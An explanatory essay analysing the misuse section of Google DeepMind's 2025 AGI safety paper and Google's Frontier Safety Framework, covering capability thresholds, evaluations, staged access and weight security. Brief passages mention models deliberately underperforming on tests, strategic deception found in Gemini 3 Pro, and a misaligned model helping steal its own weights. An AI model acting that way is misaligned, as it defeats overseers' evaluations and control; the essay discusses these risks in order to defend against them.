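# Misuse prevention and model security in Google DeepMind's 2025 AGI safety paper

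## What the paper means by misuse and how it plans to prevent it

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. It is one of the two main dangers discussed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025. In this paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without letting it do enormous damage. They use "AGI" to mean a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they thought it plausible that developers would build very powerful systems by 2030.

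The paper describes itself as a research agenda, and as a roadmap rather than a solution. In Google DeepMind's announcement of 2 April 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) also described it as a starting point for conversations with the rest of the industry. Section 5, which deals with misuse, therefore includes both techniques that were in daily use in 2025 and techniques that did not yet work, such as permanently removing a dangerous ability from a model.

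### Severe harm

Most technologies become safe by trial and error. A company releases a product in stages, uses monitoring and incident reports to find problems, and tightens its rules where they appear. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and favour it for most risks, partly because early rules can backfire. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

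The paper makes an exception for severe harm, which it defines as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A developer cannot wait for such harm to happen before deciding how to respond. During the Manhattan Project, for example, physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.

The paper leaves the exact threshold open. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, since ordinary car crashes regularly kill people, and the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. The paper says that society, not Google DeepMind, should judge the cases in between. That principle is fair but hard to act on, because a company that tests its models against danger thresholds has to set them somewhere, and in Google's own procedure, Google sets them.

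Precaution also has a downside, since people who act before the evidence is in will sometimes prepare for dangers that never come or build the wrong defence. As a compromise, the paper proposes working now on risks that depend on foreseeable abilities and deferring the more speculative ones. Deferral is only safe if AI abilities do not jump without warning, so the paper assumes rough continuity, meaning that steady increases in computing power and research effort should not produce sudden large jumps in ability. Progress could still become very fast in calendar time under this assumption.

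### Misuse and the other three risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary, because that largely decides which defences make sense. In misuse the adversary is the user: a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human checking although it "knows" they are wrong. (The authors stretch "knows" a long way. It is enough that the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict it.)

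Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, and cause a power cut. Structural risks come from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. An example is the gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to AI systems until humanity has lost control. The authors put both areas out of scope. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they think structural risks need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply.

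The paper's definition of misuse counts modifying and deploying a model as "use", as well as asking it questions, so a thief who retrains a stolen copy is misusing it. The harm must also go against the developer's intent, which excludes a developer who wants the harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's procedure for handling severe risks, defines misuse slightly differently, as the risk that threat actors use the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" to cause harm. This definition explicitly includes stolen models and does not mention the developer's intent.

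Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the four areas overlap. They give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. Because this is both misuse and misalignment, they would apply the defences from both areas. They leave any special remedies for such combinations to future work.

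That answer seems right for security around the model's weights, since good security works against anyone trying to take them. Google also counts its security measures as protection against a model that copies itself out of the company. The answer is less reassuring for defences that depend on the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this protects against a bad user only as long as the model is not working with that user.

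### Why AI could weaken existing protections

Societies already prevent most deliberate harm on this scale. Police and intelligence services stop some attacks before they happen, and the threat of prison deters others. Shah and colleagues give four reasons why capable AI could weaken these protections.

Most obviously, AI could enable more people to do serious damage, because a model could give any user weapons expertise and something like a large workforce. How much this matters depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The authors worry more about biological weapons than about chemical, radiological or nuclear ones because contagion can spread the harm, the barrier to entry is relatively low and attack seems to have a strong advantage over defence.

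AI could also help attackers avoid detection, which would undermine both policing and deterrence. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because the paper concedes that AI may help investigators too and doesn't settle which side would benefit more.

AI also disrupts existing defences. Laws, norms and controls on the spread of dangerous technology evolved around older threats, and institutions need time to adapt them. The disruption could ease if institutions caught up.

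Finally, automation lets one person act at scale. Someone who can use a car as a weapon today might use a fleet in the future. An attacker with AI also depends less on other people. The paper does not rank its reasons, but this one may deserve more weight than it gets, because accomplices can refuse, lose their nerve or go to the police.

When the paper was written, most publicly known misuse of generative AI was much milder than this. It mainly involved manipulating information through deepfakes of politicians and scam calls that impersonate someone. The paper's severe cases, in persuasion, cyberattack, biological weapons and other dangerous research, were largely forecasts.

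### The argument, premise by premise

All these dangers depend on particular things that a model can do. The authors therefore aim to make it "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to get at those abilities, and they describe three steps: test whether a model could cause severe harm, put safeguards in place if it could, then try to break the safeguards. Written out as an argument, the plan has four premises and a conclusion:

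1. To cause severe harm through misuse, a person needs particular capabilities from the model.
2. Tests can show when a model has those capabilities.
3. The developer can block bad actors' access to them.
4. Attacks on the defences can show whether the block holds.
5. So, where the block holds, the developer can judge the remaining risk to be tolerable.

Shah and colleagues claim that misuse depends on particular capabilities, and they assume that these will arise in frontier models, the most advanced of their day, built by a few central developers. They note that this assumption could fail if a dangerous capability came from several components working together, each of them easy to reproduce. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that component without them. The developer must also have thought of the route to harm in advance, or nobody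 will test for it.

The authors want to test whether a model is dangerous before protecting it heavily, because strong safeguards get in the way of legitimate uses and slow down development. They want such safeguards only where the danger justifies them. Wrongly judging a model not dangerous is therefore the more serious error, since the model then lacks the safeguards that would have caught any misuse.

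An attacker can reach a dangerous capability through the product or by stealing the model's weights. Deployment mitigations protect the product: training the model to refuse, suppressing the capability, monitoring what users do, and restricting who can use it. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft. The deployment mitigations depend on this security, because someone who has the weights can often remove the trained refusals with a little further training and can run the model outside the monitored service. In case an attacker gains access anyway, the paper also proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that the attacker can do less with the capability. It calls this societal readiness.

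The premise about attacks on the defences rests on the inference that if the developer's own staff cannot get the model to do something harmful (tested using a harmless stand-in), outsiders cannot either. Shah and colleagues themselves call this naive, because a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the staff did. They would compensate by giving the staff an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the model with looser safeguards.

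The authors concede most about the step of showing that the risk is tolerable. Attacks of this kind can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but the authors write that turning that difficulty into an estimate of overall risk needs more research. Even a sound conclusion would cover only one company's model, and an attacker who meets good defences there can switch to another developer's worse-defended model. The authors therefore call governance at least as important as the technical work and want all frontier developers to adopt such safeguards.

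### Safety cases

A safety case is the document that is meant to make this argument for a particular model. Shah and colleagues define it, following a British Ministry of Defence standard, as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Because a safety case covers only a given application and environment, a developer might have a good one for letting fifty vetted researchers use a model but not for releasing it to the public.

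An inability safety case is an argument that the model is too weak to enable severe harm. The developer supports it by showing that the model does badly at tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. The argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so it needs no assumptions about how well they work. The developer can no longer use it once the model becomes too capable.

From then on the developer needs a safeguard safety case, which is an argument that the mitigations will hold against attackers even though the model has dangerous capabilities. The paper's name for this is inconsistent. It is "red teamed" in the summary, after red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own defences, then a "control safety case" at the start of Section 5 and a "safeguard safety case" by the end of that section. The last name is the clearest, because "red teamed" refers to the evidence and not the claim, and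 "control" is also the paper's word for containing a misaligned model, which is a different problem.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) almost eleven months before Shah and colleagues published their account of the reasoning behind it. The FSF is a set of protocols for testing Google's most advanced models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards and release. Its main tool is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a threshold at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Other developers have similar documents, and the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve in total, including Google's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

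Google DeepMind lists four versions:

| Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First CCLs, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended levels of security for the CCLs |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation; safety case reviews for some large internal deployments |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm; stricter recommended security |

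Google DeepMind (2024) described version 1.0 of the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025. Version 2.0 was current when the paper appeared. By then, Google DeepMind (2025) reported, the company had used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0, part of Google's main family of models. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained the later changes in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*.

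Shah and colleagues write that the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) puts their misuse strategy into practice. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google divides its process into five stages that follow the paper's argument almost step for step: identify the risks, assess what the model could do without safeguards, apply mitigations, assess the risk that remains, and decide whether to accept it. Google also lists possible safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on users' identity, and cites Section 5 of the paper in a footnote. The footnote does not commit Google to anything in that section. The list gives measures that a suite of safeguards "may include", and Google leaves the choice open until a model reaches a threshold.

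The two documents also differ over when a safety case is needed. Shah and colleagues call for one even when a model is weak, in the form of an inability case. Google requires a safety case only once a model has reached a CCL. If a model is below every CCL, Google deems the risk acceptable based on the capability assessment alone. The reasoning is the same as in an inability case, but nobody has to write it up with its assumptions stated so that others can challenge them.

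## How to tell whether a model is dangerous

### Threat modelling and thresholds

Shah and colleagues start with threat modelling, a practice from computer security. Before testing a model, the developer describes the likely attackers and their motives, works out how the model would add to their capabilities, traces the most plausible routes to severe harm and estimates the damage from each. This shows which abilities to test for, which safeguards would help and how strong those safeguards need to be.

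Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a worked example for cyberattacks. Google's staff studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost, and the staff estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have much less history to study, and Google calls its estimates of their harm highly uncertain.

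The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. Shah and colleagues define this as the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. They think developers can set thresholds for current and near-future models but not for models far beyond those, and they expect developers to revise them as society adapts. A developer that debates a threshold after seeing a test result can raise it to keep the model below it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers agree on thresholds when they design the tests rather than debate them during the evaluation.

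### Four kinds of test

Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur can build a bioweapon with a model's help, so developers use safer substitutes called proxy tasks. Shah and colleagues list four kinds.

Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has the relevant knowledge. A program can mark them, so they are easy to repeat on each new version of the model. Google uses several outside sets of biology and chemistry questions. It asks each question several times and shuffles the answer options, in case their order affects which one the model picks.

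A person has to judge the model's answers to open-ended questions. Google varies the imagined attacker's resources, equipment and aims, and its reviewers check whether the answers are detailed enough to act on and go beyond what is already on the web.

Agent tasks require the model to act, so researchers connect it to scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Google's main cyber test has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. The model can run commands and scripts and search the web, and it gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. It passes a challenge if any attempt succeeds, which is sensible because a real attacker can also keep trying.

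Human uplift trials measure how much better people do at a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help. Shah and colleagues consider them most useful when other tests leave it unclear how much a model would help an attacker. They prefer graded scores to pass or fail for all four kinds of test, so that developers can see when a model is approaching a threshold.

### Elicitation

A model may get a low score because it is weak or because the testers did not get the best out of it. Elicitation is the attempt to draw out more of the model's ability with further training, better prompts, tools or more computing time per answer. Testers want to find out what a motivated attacker could get the model to do with comparable effort.

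How a model is tested can greatly change its score. Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, by up to 20 times by letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. That was the best case, and a score can only rise that much if it starts low. Even so, a developer that had tested without these techniques would have badly underestimated what the model could do for an attacker.

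Testers also need a version of the model that is not restricted by its safeguards, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability, and someone who steals a copy can remove the refusals.

### The safety buffer

Developers cannot test constantly, so a model could reach a dangerous level of capability between two rounds of tests. To prevent this, they set an alert threshold below that level, and the gap between the two is called the safety buffer.

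Some invented numbers show how large it has to be. Suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 80, that scores rise by 5 points a month, and that the developer tests every three months. Scores can rise 15 points between tests, so the alert must sound at 65 or below. An alert set at 70 would miss a model that scored 69 in January and 84 in April. If the developer needs two more months to build safeguards after the alert, the buffer has to cover five months of growth, or 25 points, and the alert must sound at 55. In general:

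*alert threshold = danger score − monthly rise × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)*

This only works if scores rise without large jumps. If a new training method added 30 points at once, a model could go from 54, just under the alert, to 84 with no warning. The paper's continuity assumption rules out such jumps, but it still allows progress to speed up in calendar time, for instance if AI accelerates its own development. The buffer could then be too small. If the monthly rise in the example doubled to 10 points, the alert would have to be set at 30.

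A buffer measured in months therefore also assumes that progress keeps a steady pace. The paper mentions that developers can instead measure the buffer in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, as Anthropic did in 2024. That fits the continuity assumption better, although safeguards still take calendar time to build. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows the company to test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer. But the company sets those thresholds only "marginally" earlier than the CCLs, which leaves little margin if progress suddenly accelerates.

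### Testing the inability argument

Written out, an inability safety case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that could enable severe harm would do well on the proxy tasks.
2. The threshold score is no higher than the point where the danger begins.
3. The testers drew out as much ability as an attacker could.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. The model scored below the threshold.
6. So the model is too weak to enable severe harm.

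Proxy tasks can overstate or understate a model's ability to cause harm, but only understating it would make a dangerous model look safe. Google treats the knowledge in its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. If that is right, a low score is good evidence that a model lacks the ability, while a high score is much weaker evidence that it has it, because laboratory work also takes practical skill that written questions do not measure.

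In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with the practical part by running a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered preliminary results from what may be the same trial. That trial, run by Panoplia Laboratories, compared novices using AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet.

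This result is reassuring about beginners and suggests that written tests can overstate the danger beginners pose. However, a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and the result may not apply to trained people. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro's chemical and biological abilities found that it might save technically trained users time, but that less trained users got minimal and sometimes negative value from it.

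The second premise is difficult to check because the thresholds are vague. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. They say that deciding how much is meaningful and which weapons count takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. In practice, Google's experts judge the results as a whole. That may be the best anyone can do, but an outsider cannot reproduce the judgement from the published scores.

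Elicitation has no natural stopping point, since there is always another way to improve a model's performance. Shah and colleagues consider requiring testers to put in more effort than any likely attacker, but think this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave open how much effort is enough. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on an upper limit on what attackers could achieve, and a test with moderate effort gives only an estimate.

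New techniques can also appear after release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), whose classification of safety cases the DeepMind paper adopts, therefore calls for a large margin between the model's score and the danger level. Google's procedure covers this risk only in part. Google considers a fresh assessment when a new version of a model is materially more capable, but a new prompting technique can make an old version more capable too, and Google would have to notice that through its monitoring after release.

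The fourth premise fails if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Shah and colleagues discuss this only briefly, when they say they want active elicitation partly to check that nobody has altered a model to fail tests it could pass. By October 2026 Google was treating the problem as a separate topic, with a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the CBRN part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

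The year before, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro solved only 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without detection, so it was probably poor at hiding its abilities. But outside testers found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The low scores are also not conclusive, because a model that was good at hiding its abilities could hide them in these tests too.

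### How Google's thresholds changed

For Google's models, the second premise depends on how the company words its CCLs. The wording changed considerably between Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). Version 3.1 kept the new misuse CCLs and added the lower thresholds, which Google calls Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs).

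| Area | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Significant help for an attacker with few resources, substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Same CCL, plus a TCL |
| Cyber | Two CCLs: drastically cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations; at least tenfold savings on high-impact attacks | One CCL: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Same CCL, no TCL |
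| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | Exploratory CCL: systematic, substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Same CCL, no TCL |
| AI research | Two CCLs, in the misuse group | Two CCLs, in a group of their own | Two CCLs, grouped with misalignment |

The older wording mostly describes what a model can do, while the newer wording describes the harm that would follow. The change makes sense because harm is what matters, but it makes the thresholds harder to check. Researchers can at least try to measure a tenfold saving. To estimate "additional expected harm", they have to combine the model's abilities with guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

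Google measures how much a model would help someone cause harm compared with a world without generative AI. This is stricter than the paper's comparison with existing tools, because the measured help doesn't shrink when a rival has an equally dangerous model.

Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations. Version 3.1 would have been a natural place to restore it as a lower tier, but its only misuse TCL is for CBRN.

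In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind treated AI research as a misuse risk because someone might use a model to build other powerful models unsafely. Since version 3.0, it has worried more broadly that a model capable of AI research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks of every kind, even if no one uses it maliciously.

Google calls research on harmful manipulation "nascent", and its test is simple. In a study with 610 participants, some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers then compared how much the participants' opinions and willingness to donate or sign a petition changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were both more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but neither came near the alert threshold, and there was no significant difference between the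 two models.

### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 Argon

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that early evidence suggested frontier models did not meaningfully help bad actors cause severe harm. The inability argument, that a model is safe from misuse because it can't give such help, was enough for the models of the day, but within months it had become harder to defend.

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card dates from August 2025, reached the alert thresholds for both cyber and CBRN. At first Google could not rule out that Deep Think had also reached the CBRN CCL, but further analysis convinced the company that it had not.

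Gemini 3 Pro, which followed in November 2025, did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, but by then Google had switched to version 3.0 of its framework, which it considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Google had published the new wording two months earlier, so it did not change the rules in response to this model's results. Its models had not become worse at biology. Gemini 3 Pro did better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and showed no significant change on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. The new standard may well be better, since expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers generally lacked the detail and novelty an attacker would need. But because the standard changed, the results for Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro are not directly comparable, and they do not show that the danger fell.

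The trend in cyber is easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold again. But Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL because it completed none of 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. That result supports the conclusion, but it is a poor guide to how far below the CCL the model was, because a model that fails at the last step of every attack gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. Graded scores are better for this reason. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents, reported a further increase in cyber abilities and again placed the model above the alert threshold and below the CCL.

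Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, first to vetted cyber defenders, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google reportedly could not rule out that the model had reached the biological and cyber CCLs. Google's safety report on the model is consistent with that, since its chapter on misuse safeguards covers cyber and CBRN but not manipulation. This is only weak confirmation, because Google was already using safeguards in both areas for models it had judged to be below the CCLs.

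"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "reached". Google uses it when its evidence and threat models, with a margin for uncertainty, are not enough to exclude the possibility that a model has reached a capability level. The model may be that capable, or the tests may no longer be hard enough to tell. The difference hardly matters for an inability safety case, because the developer has to show that the model is too weak and cannot do so without ruling out the opposite. Hong and colleagues' trial cannot show this for Gemini 4 Argon either, because the models they tested were more than a year older.

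Clymer and colleagues expected this kind of argument to stop working as AI systems became more capable. They rated it weak in scalability because an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. If the reported finding is right, Google could rely on inability arguments in biology and cyber for only about 18 months after the paper appeared, and the case for releasing Gemini 4 Argon had to rest on its safeguards.

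## Restricting who can use the model and who can copy it

Once a model has dangerous abilities, it matters who can use it and who can copy it. A company can withdraw a customer's permission to use the model on its servers, but someone who has a copy of the weights doesn't need permission.

### Vetting users

In Section 5.5, Shah and colleagues propose two policies on access to dangerous abilities. The use-case policy sets out what people may do with such an ability, such as testing the security of their own network. The user policy sets out who may have it and what the developer must find out about them first. This approach is based on banks' "know your customer" checks, in which a bank establishes who a client is before opening an account and then watches for transactions that don't fit the client's profile.

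AI developers also need to keep monitoring users after approving them, because an applicant may have lied or may have their password stolen. If a hospital gets access to test its own network and then starts probing a bank's, the developer should notice and revoke its access. The paper also proposes staged release, in which the developer starts with a small trusted group and widens access as it learns how people use the model. If the policies turn out to be wrong, fewer people can exploit the mistake.

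Unlike banks, which must make these checks by law, AI developers mostly vet people by choice. A client rejected by one bank will face similar questions at the next, but a person rejected by one AI developer may not face them at another.

### One model or two

The paper describes two designs for restricting access. In one, everyone uses the same model, and the system checks a user's permissions when they ask for something dangerous. In the other, the developer runs two models and gives only vetted users the one with full abilities.

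Suppose a security researcher finds a flaw in a hospital's records software and asks the model for a working attack, to convince the manufacturer that the flaw is serious. A criminal would ask for the same thing, so the wording of the request cannot show which of them is asking.

With a single model, a researcher can work without any check on her permissions until she asks for attack code. The system then looks up her account and either answers or refuses. Most users never encounter this check, and permissions can be narrow, allowing her to get help with cyberattacks but not with virology. However, the system has to recognise every dangerous request. A criminal who splits an attack into twenty innocent-looking programming questions may never trigger the check.

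With two models, the researcher applies for access to the full model before she starts. If the public model really lacks the dangerous ability, the developer does not have to recognise dangerous requests to it. But developers do not yet know how to remove an ability reliably, so the public model is likely to be a similar model with stricter refusals, and a criminal who gets past them can use the ability. The developer also has to test and maintain two versions, and a thief who steals a vetted user's login gets the full model with no further check. Until developers can remove abilities reliably, the main benefit of a second model is that it spares vetted users many needless refusals.

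Either way, the protection burdens the researcher. She has to identify herself and accept that the developer may keep records of her work, which could amount to a list of unfixed security flaws in hospital software. If approval takes two weeks, the hospital may stay exposed for two weeks longer. If she is self-employed, she may not get approval at all, because an individual, even an honest one, is harder to check than a large organisation with a long record.

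Developers can reduce the loss of privacy. In November 2026 Google introduced a label that lets a company reselling its models, or building an app on them, attach an anonymised identifier to each user's requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google can then trace a violation to one user without learning that person's name, and doesn't have to act against the app's whole project. The identifier helps Google follow up on violations but doesn't help it vet users, because it doesn't show whether someone is a security researcher.

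### Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind Program

Google put much of this into practice with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. Vetted cyber defenders got the model first. They and Google's internal teams were to receive a version without cyber guardrails, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to get access next. Google said it needed a phased release to make abilities at this level available safely, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails based on early testers' feedback.

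The defenders came from the Fairwind Program, the only scheme listed under "Trusted Access" in Google's safety report on the model. According to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Google had launched it four weeks earlier with more than 650 partners. The program prioritized governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on. Members initially got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model further trained for security work, and could use it in CodeMender, an agent that finds, verifies and repairs flaws in code.

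Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets out the conditions for membership. Google checks each applicant organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may use the models for authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, if the purpose is defence or academic research. They must use phishing-resistant logins, may give access only to their internal security teams, and may not share or resell that access.

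These terms cover most of what Shah and colleagues ask for, but members have to do part of the continuing check themselves by tracking their own employees' use. That is a lot of trust to place in so many organisations. If each of 650 members gave access to 20 people, 13,000 people would have a model without cyber guardrails. Google's own staff could also misuse a model, but in its Frontier Safety Framework, Google judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders, and it requires no additional safeguards.

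Google Cloud made the ordinary version of Argon generally available on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement. A separate model, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, remained open only to approved Fairwind members. This looks like the two-model design, except that the public version is also a strong cyber model, which customers can use in CodeMender to find and fix vulnerabilities. The restriction therefore applies to the version with fewer guardrails rather than to cyber ability in general.

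Flynn describes early access as a "vital adaptation window" in which defenders can repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities. Thirteen days is short for a hospital that has to test a patch before installing it. Google Cloud later made Gemini 4 Carbon and its cyber version generally available on the same day in November, and the cyber version of Gemini 4 Neon came five days after the ordinary one. Fairwind members still faced fewer refusals, but the general release of these models gave them no head start.

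Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Google also offers to its cloud customers, is closer to the one-model design. Verified organisations use the same Claude models as everyone else, but without Anthropic's default restrictions on work that could be used for either attack or defence.

Both schemes admit organisations, so the self-employed researcher would struggle to join either. She could use the ordinary Argon, but how much she loses depends on how often its guardrails block legitimate work. Biologists may be worse off, because Google's safety report lists no trusted-access scheme for biology, even though Google reportedly also could not rule out that Argon had reached its biological threshold.

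### Protecting the weights

All these checks stop working if someone steals the weights, and the company cannot take the copy back. The thief still needs enough computing power to run a very large model, which rules out many individuals, but a government or a large criminal group could rent or buy that computing power.

In Section 5.6, Shah and colleagues propose three layers of protection. The first is least-privilege access, which gives each person and program only the access their work requires. For example, someone who measures a model's test scores needs its answers but doesn't need access to its weights. Shah and colleagues particularly want to limit how many people can access the weights without a colleague's approval.

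Staff still have to train and test the model, so the next layer is a hardened environment with narrow interfaces. Researchers send permitted commands to a protected system and get results back, so security staff can concentrate on defending those few routes. An interface can also limit how much data leaves. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day could leave the machines that hold it, a thief would need 200 days to copy it, which would give the company time to notice. The limit is harder to enforce on machines that serve the public, because they send out a lot of data in normal use.

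The last layer is encryption in use. Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls that computer can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this with special hardware. The chip sets aside a sealed area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read, and it produces a signed record of the software loaded there. A separate key server releases the decryption key only if the record matches a list of approved software.

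Confidential computing suits a finished model that runs the same software every day. Training is harder to protect because it spreads the weights over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and every link between them needs protection. Researchers also change their code often, and each change needs fresh approval. They look at the model's internal values to find faults, and each tool they use for this could leak the weights. Confidential computing also does not help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights.

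People can also partly copy a model through ordinary use, by training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures don't measure how much of Claude's ability the other models gained. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this kind of copying, but checking users' identities helps because it makes thousands of false accounts harder to open.

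### How much security Google recommends

Google describes its security goals with a scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's five levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers. Google has added a level, called 2+, between the second and third.

| Level | Attackers that security at this level should stop | CCLs for which Google recommends it in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
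| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None |
| 2+ | The same, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | AI research: substantial acceleration of progress |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | AI research: full automation of any Google team working on AI capabilities |
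| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | None |

Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for the misuse CCLs in version 2.0 of the framework, and Google raised this to 2+ in version 3.1. The additional measures for level 2+ may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries and 24-hour incident response.

The change is an improvement because it addresses roughly the same attackers as RAND's level 3. But it leaves out measures to prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone, which Shah and colleagues consider important. Google lists those measures under level 3, which it recommends only for AI research. Google also adopts RAND's goals without committing to RAND's lists of specific measures, so outsiders cannot check its security against them. However, Google says its actual security may often exceed the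 recommended minimum.

### Should the level be higher?

Google's reason for stopping at 2+ for CBRN is that the people a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is probably true, but a more capable thief could sell or leak the weights to them. Similarly, in 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers used one to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. Google itself warns that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging, so it should consider the strongest thief who might pass them on, not only the weak attacker who would use them.

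For cyber, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights, but considers more security "likely not warranted" because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and because stronger security would slow innovation. This is its least convincing argument. Protection at level 2+ is not designed to stop such states. Defenders also need time to adapt, as the Fairwind Program assumes, and a state that stole a new model could use it before they had adapted.

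Moderate security is easier to justify for harmful manipulation. Google expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale use, so people would have some chance to notice a campaign and respond.

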